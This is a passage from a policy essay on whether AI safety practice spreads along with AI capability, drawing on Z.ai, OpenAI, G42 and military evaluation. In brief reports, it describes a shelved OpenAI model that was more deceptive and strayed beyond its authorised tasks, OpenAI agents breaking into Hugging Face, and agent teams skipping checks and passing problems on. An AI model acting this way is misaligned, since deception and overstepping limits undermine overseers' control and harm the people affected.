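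Capability: December 2025 to June 2026 = 6 months

Publishing a framework: September 2023 to after December 2025 = more than 27 months

Applying one: May 2025 to August 2026 = 15 months

On these figures, Z.ai took at least twice as long to adopt the leaders' safety practice as to match their capability. Counting a two-week delay as equivalent to lasting protections makes the 15-month figure generous to Z.ai.

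The result depends heavily on the choice of milestone, however. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for the same reason four months later. Z.ai had little reason to hold back its previous models, which were much worse at hacking. GLM-5.3 also scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so by this measure Z.ai became cautious at about the same time as it gained the capability. Z.ai also copied the form of Anthropic's response. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a trusted-access programme that reserved sensitive features for approved security partners, and Baptista and Chen quote an observer who compared another of Z.ai's plans to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters after a fortnight, whereas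 Anthropic had kept those of Mythos Preview.

Z.ai took a long time to publish a framework even though it could easily have adapted a competitor's, so it evidently lacked a strong enough reason to publish sooner. If that is typical, a clause that obliges a supplier to hand over its safety documents would not give recipients the incentive they lack.

Even a published framework would have revealed little about Z.ai's practice. Readers cannot tell from such a document whether the tests were any good, whether staff ran them before the launch date was fixed, or whether anyone could have cancelled the launch, which only an actual cancellation could prove.

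### Holding back a finished model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

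A recipient could get the tests and the pass mark in a file, but not the safety culture that leads managers to accept a bad result when they have already paid to train the model and plan to launch it in a few weeks.

The decision may have set OpenAI back only weeks, because it already had other strong models on sale and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with one product and impatient investors would be under more pressure to release. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so a company that can stop a release is not necessarily careful in everything else.

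Safety practice matters after release too, even when every user has the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of them on software and consulting work. The teams could act less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

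So a recipient could download a model that behaves well on its own and make it less safe by how it organises the copies. The developer's tests of the single model would not detect this. The safe way to organise copies is unusually easy to transfer, though, because a supplier can explain it in a sentence and a recipient can follow it the same day. A human organisation would find such a change harder, as Bangladesh's garment factories did with their safety committees.

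### Military buyers and their capacity to test

Armed forces are the AI customers most likely to use a technology transfer clause, and they have published the least about how they test what they get. India is a partial exception. In October 2024 its defence ministry launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces, which covers what evaluators should look for, including reliability, robustness and safety. India has not published how many evaluators it has, what systems they have tested or whether they have rejected any.

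Even the United States, which would be the supplier in many deals, is short of testing capacity, and this limits how much testing skill it can pass on. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies want industry to provide an "evaluation harness" to standardise their tests of AI systems, according to PubKGroup, a publisher of news for government contractors. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that CAISI has been looking for companies that can quickly get newly released open-weight models running for its tests. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

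Chinese military writers have similar worries. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts who doubted that their armed forces could test AI systems well enough to trust them. These articles may not reflect what happens inside the armed forces, since experts may stress a shortage to win funding. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Energy use and slow responses have so far limited their use in the field.

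The same report urges the US government to publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The Japanese institute's work on GLM-5.3 shows the risk of working that fast. Running the 41 tasks took about 74 hours of recorded computing time, although a tester could run many of them at once, and the first set of results was misleading. A defence ministry with a small team and a deadline could easily approve a system based on a test that had not worked.

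The Emirati drone venture between EDGE and Anduril may show whether a recipient can do better, because Emirati engineers are to take part in the design. If they also help decide which trials a drone must pass, they could learn testing from professional testers. The companies' announcements do not mention Emirati engineers having a role in choosing the trials.

### Developers that learned without a clause

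Few of the developers in these tests and surveys acquired their skills through a technology transfer clause. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded in 2019, built on published research, its own experiments and engineers trained in China or abroad, as did DeepSeek and Moonshot. American officials would add distillation to that list. The results are therefore good evidence for the second claim, that safety can lag capability when AI know-how spreads. They are barely relevant to the third claim, that a clause causes the lag, and at most count slightly against it, because safety lagged without a clause here, as it did in China's nuclear weapons programme.

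G42 is closer to a real test because of its agreement with Microsoft on responsible AI. It signed the same commitments in Seoul as Z.ai and published its safety framework in February 2025, on time and 17 months after Anthropic's. Contact with an American supplier may have helped, though G42 also had more reason than Z.ai to reassure the US government, which controlled its supply of chips. G42's own models were well behind the leaders, so the framework had not yet required it to give anything up. A better comparison will be possible when G42 trains a large model on its new chips. CAISI could then run the same safeguard tests on that model and an equally capable Chinese one, and ask both companies for records of any releases they had delayed.
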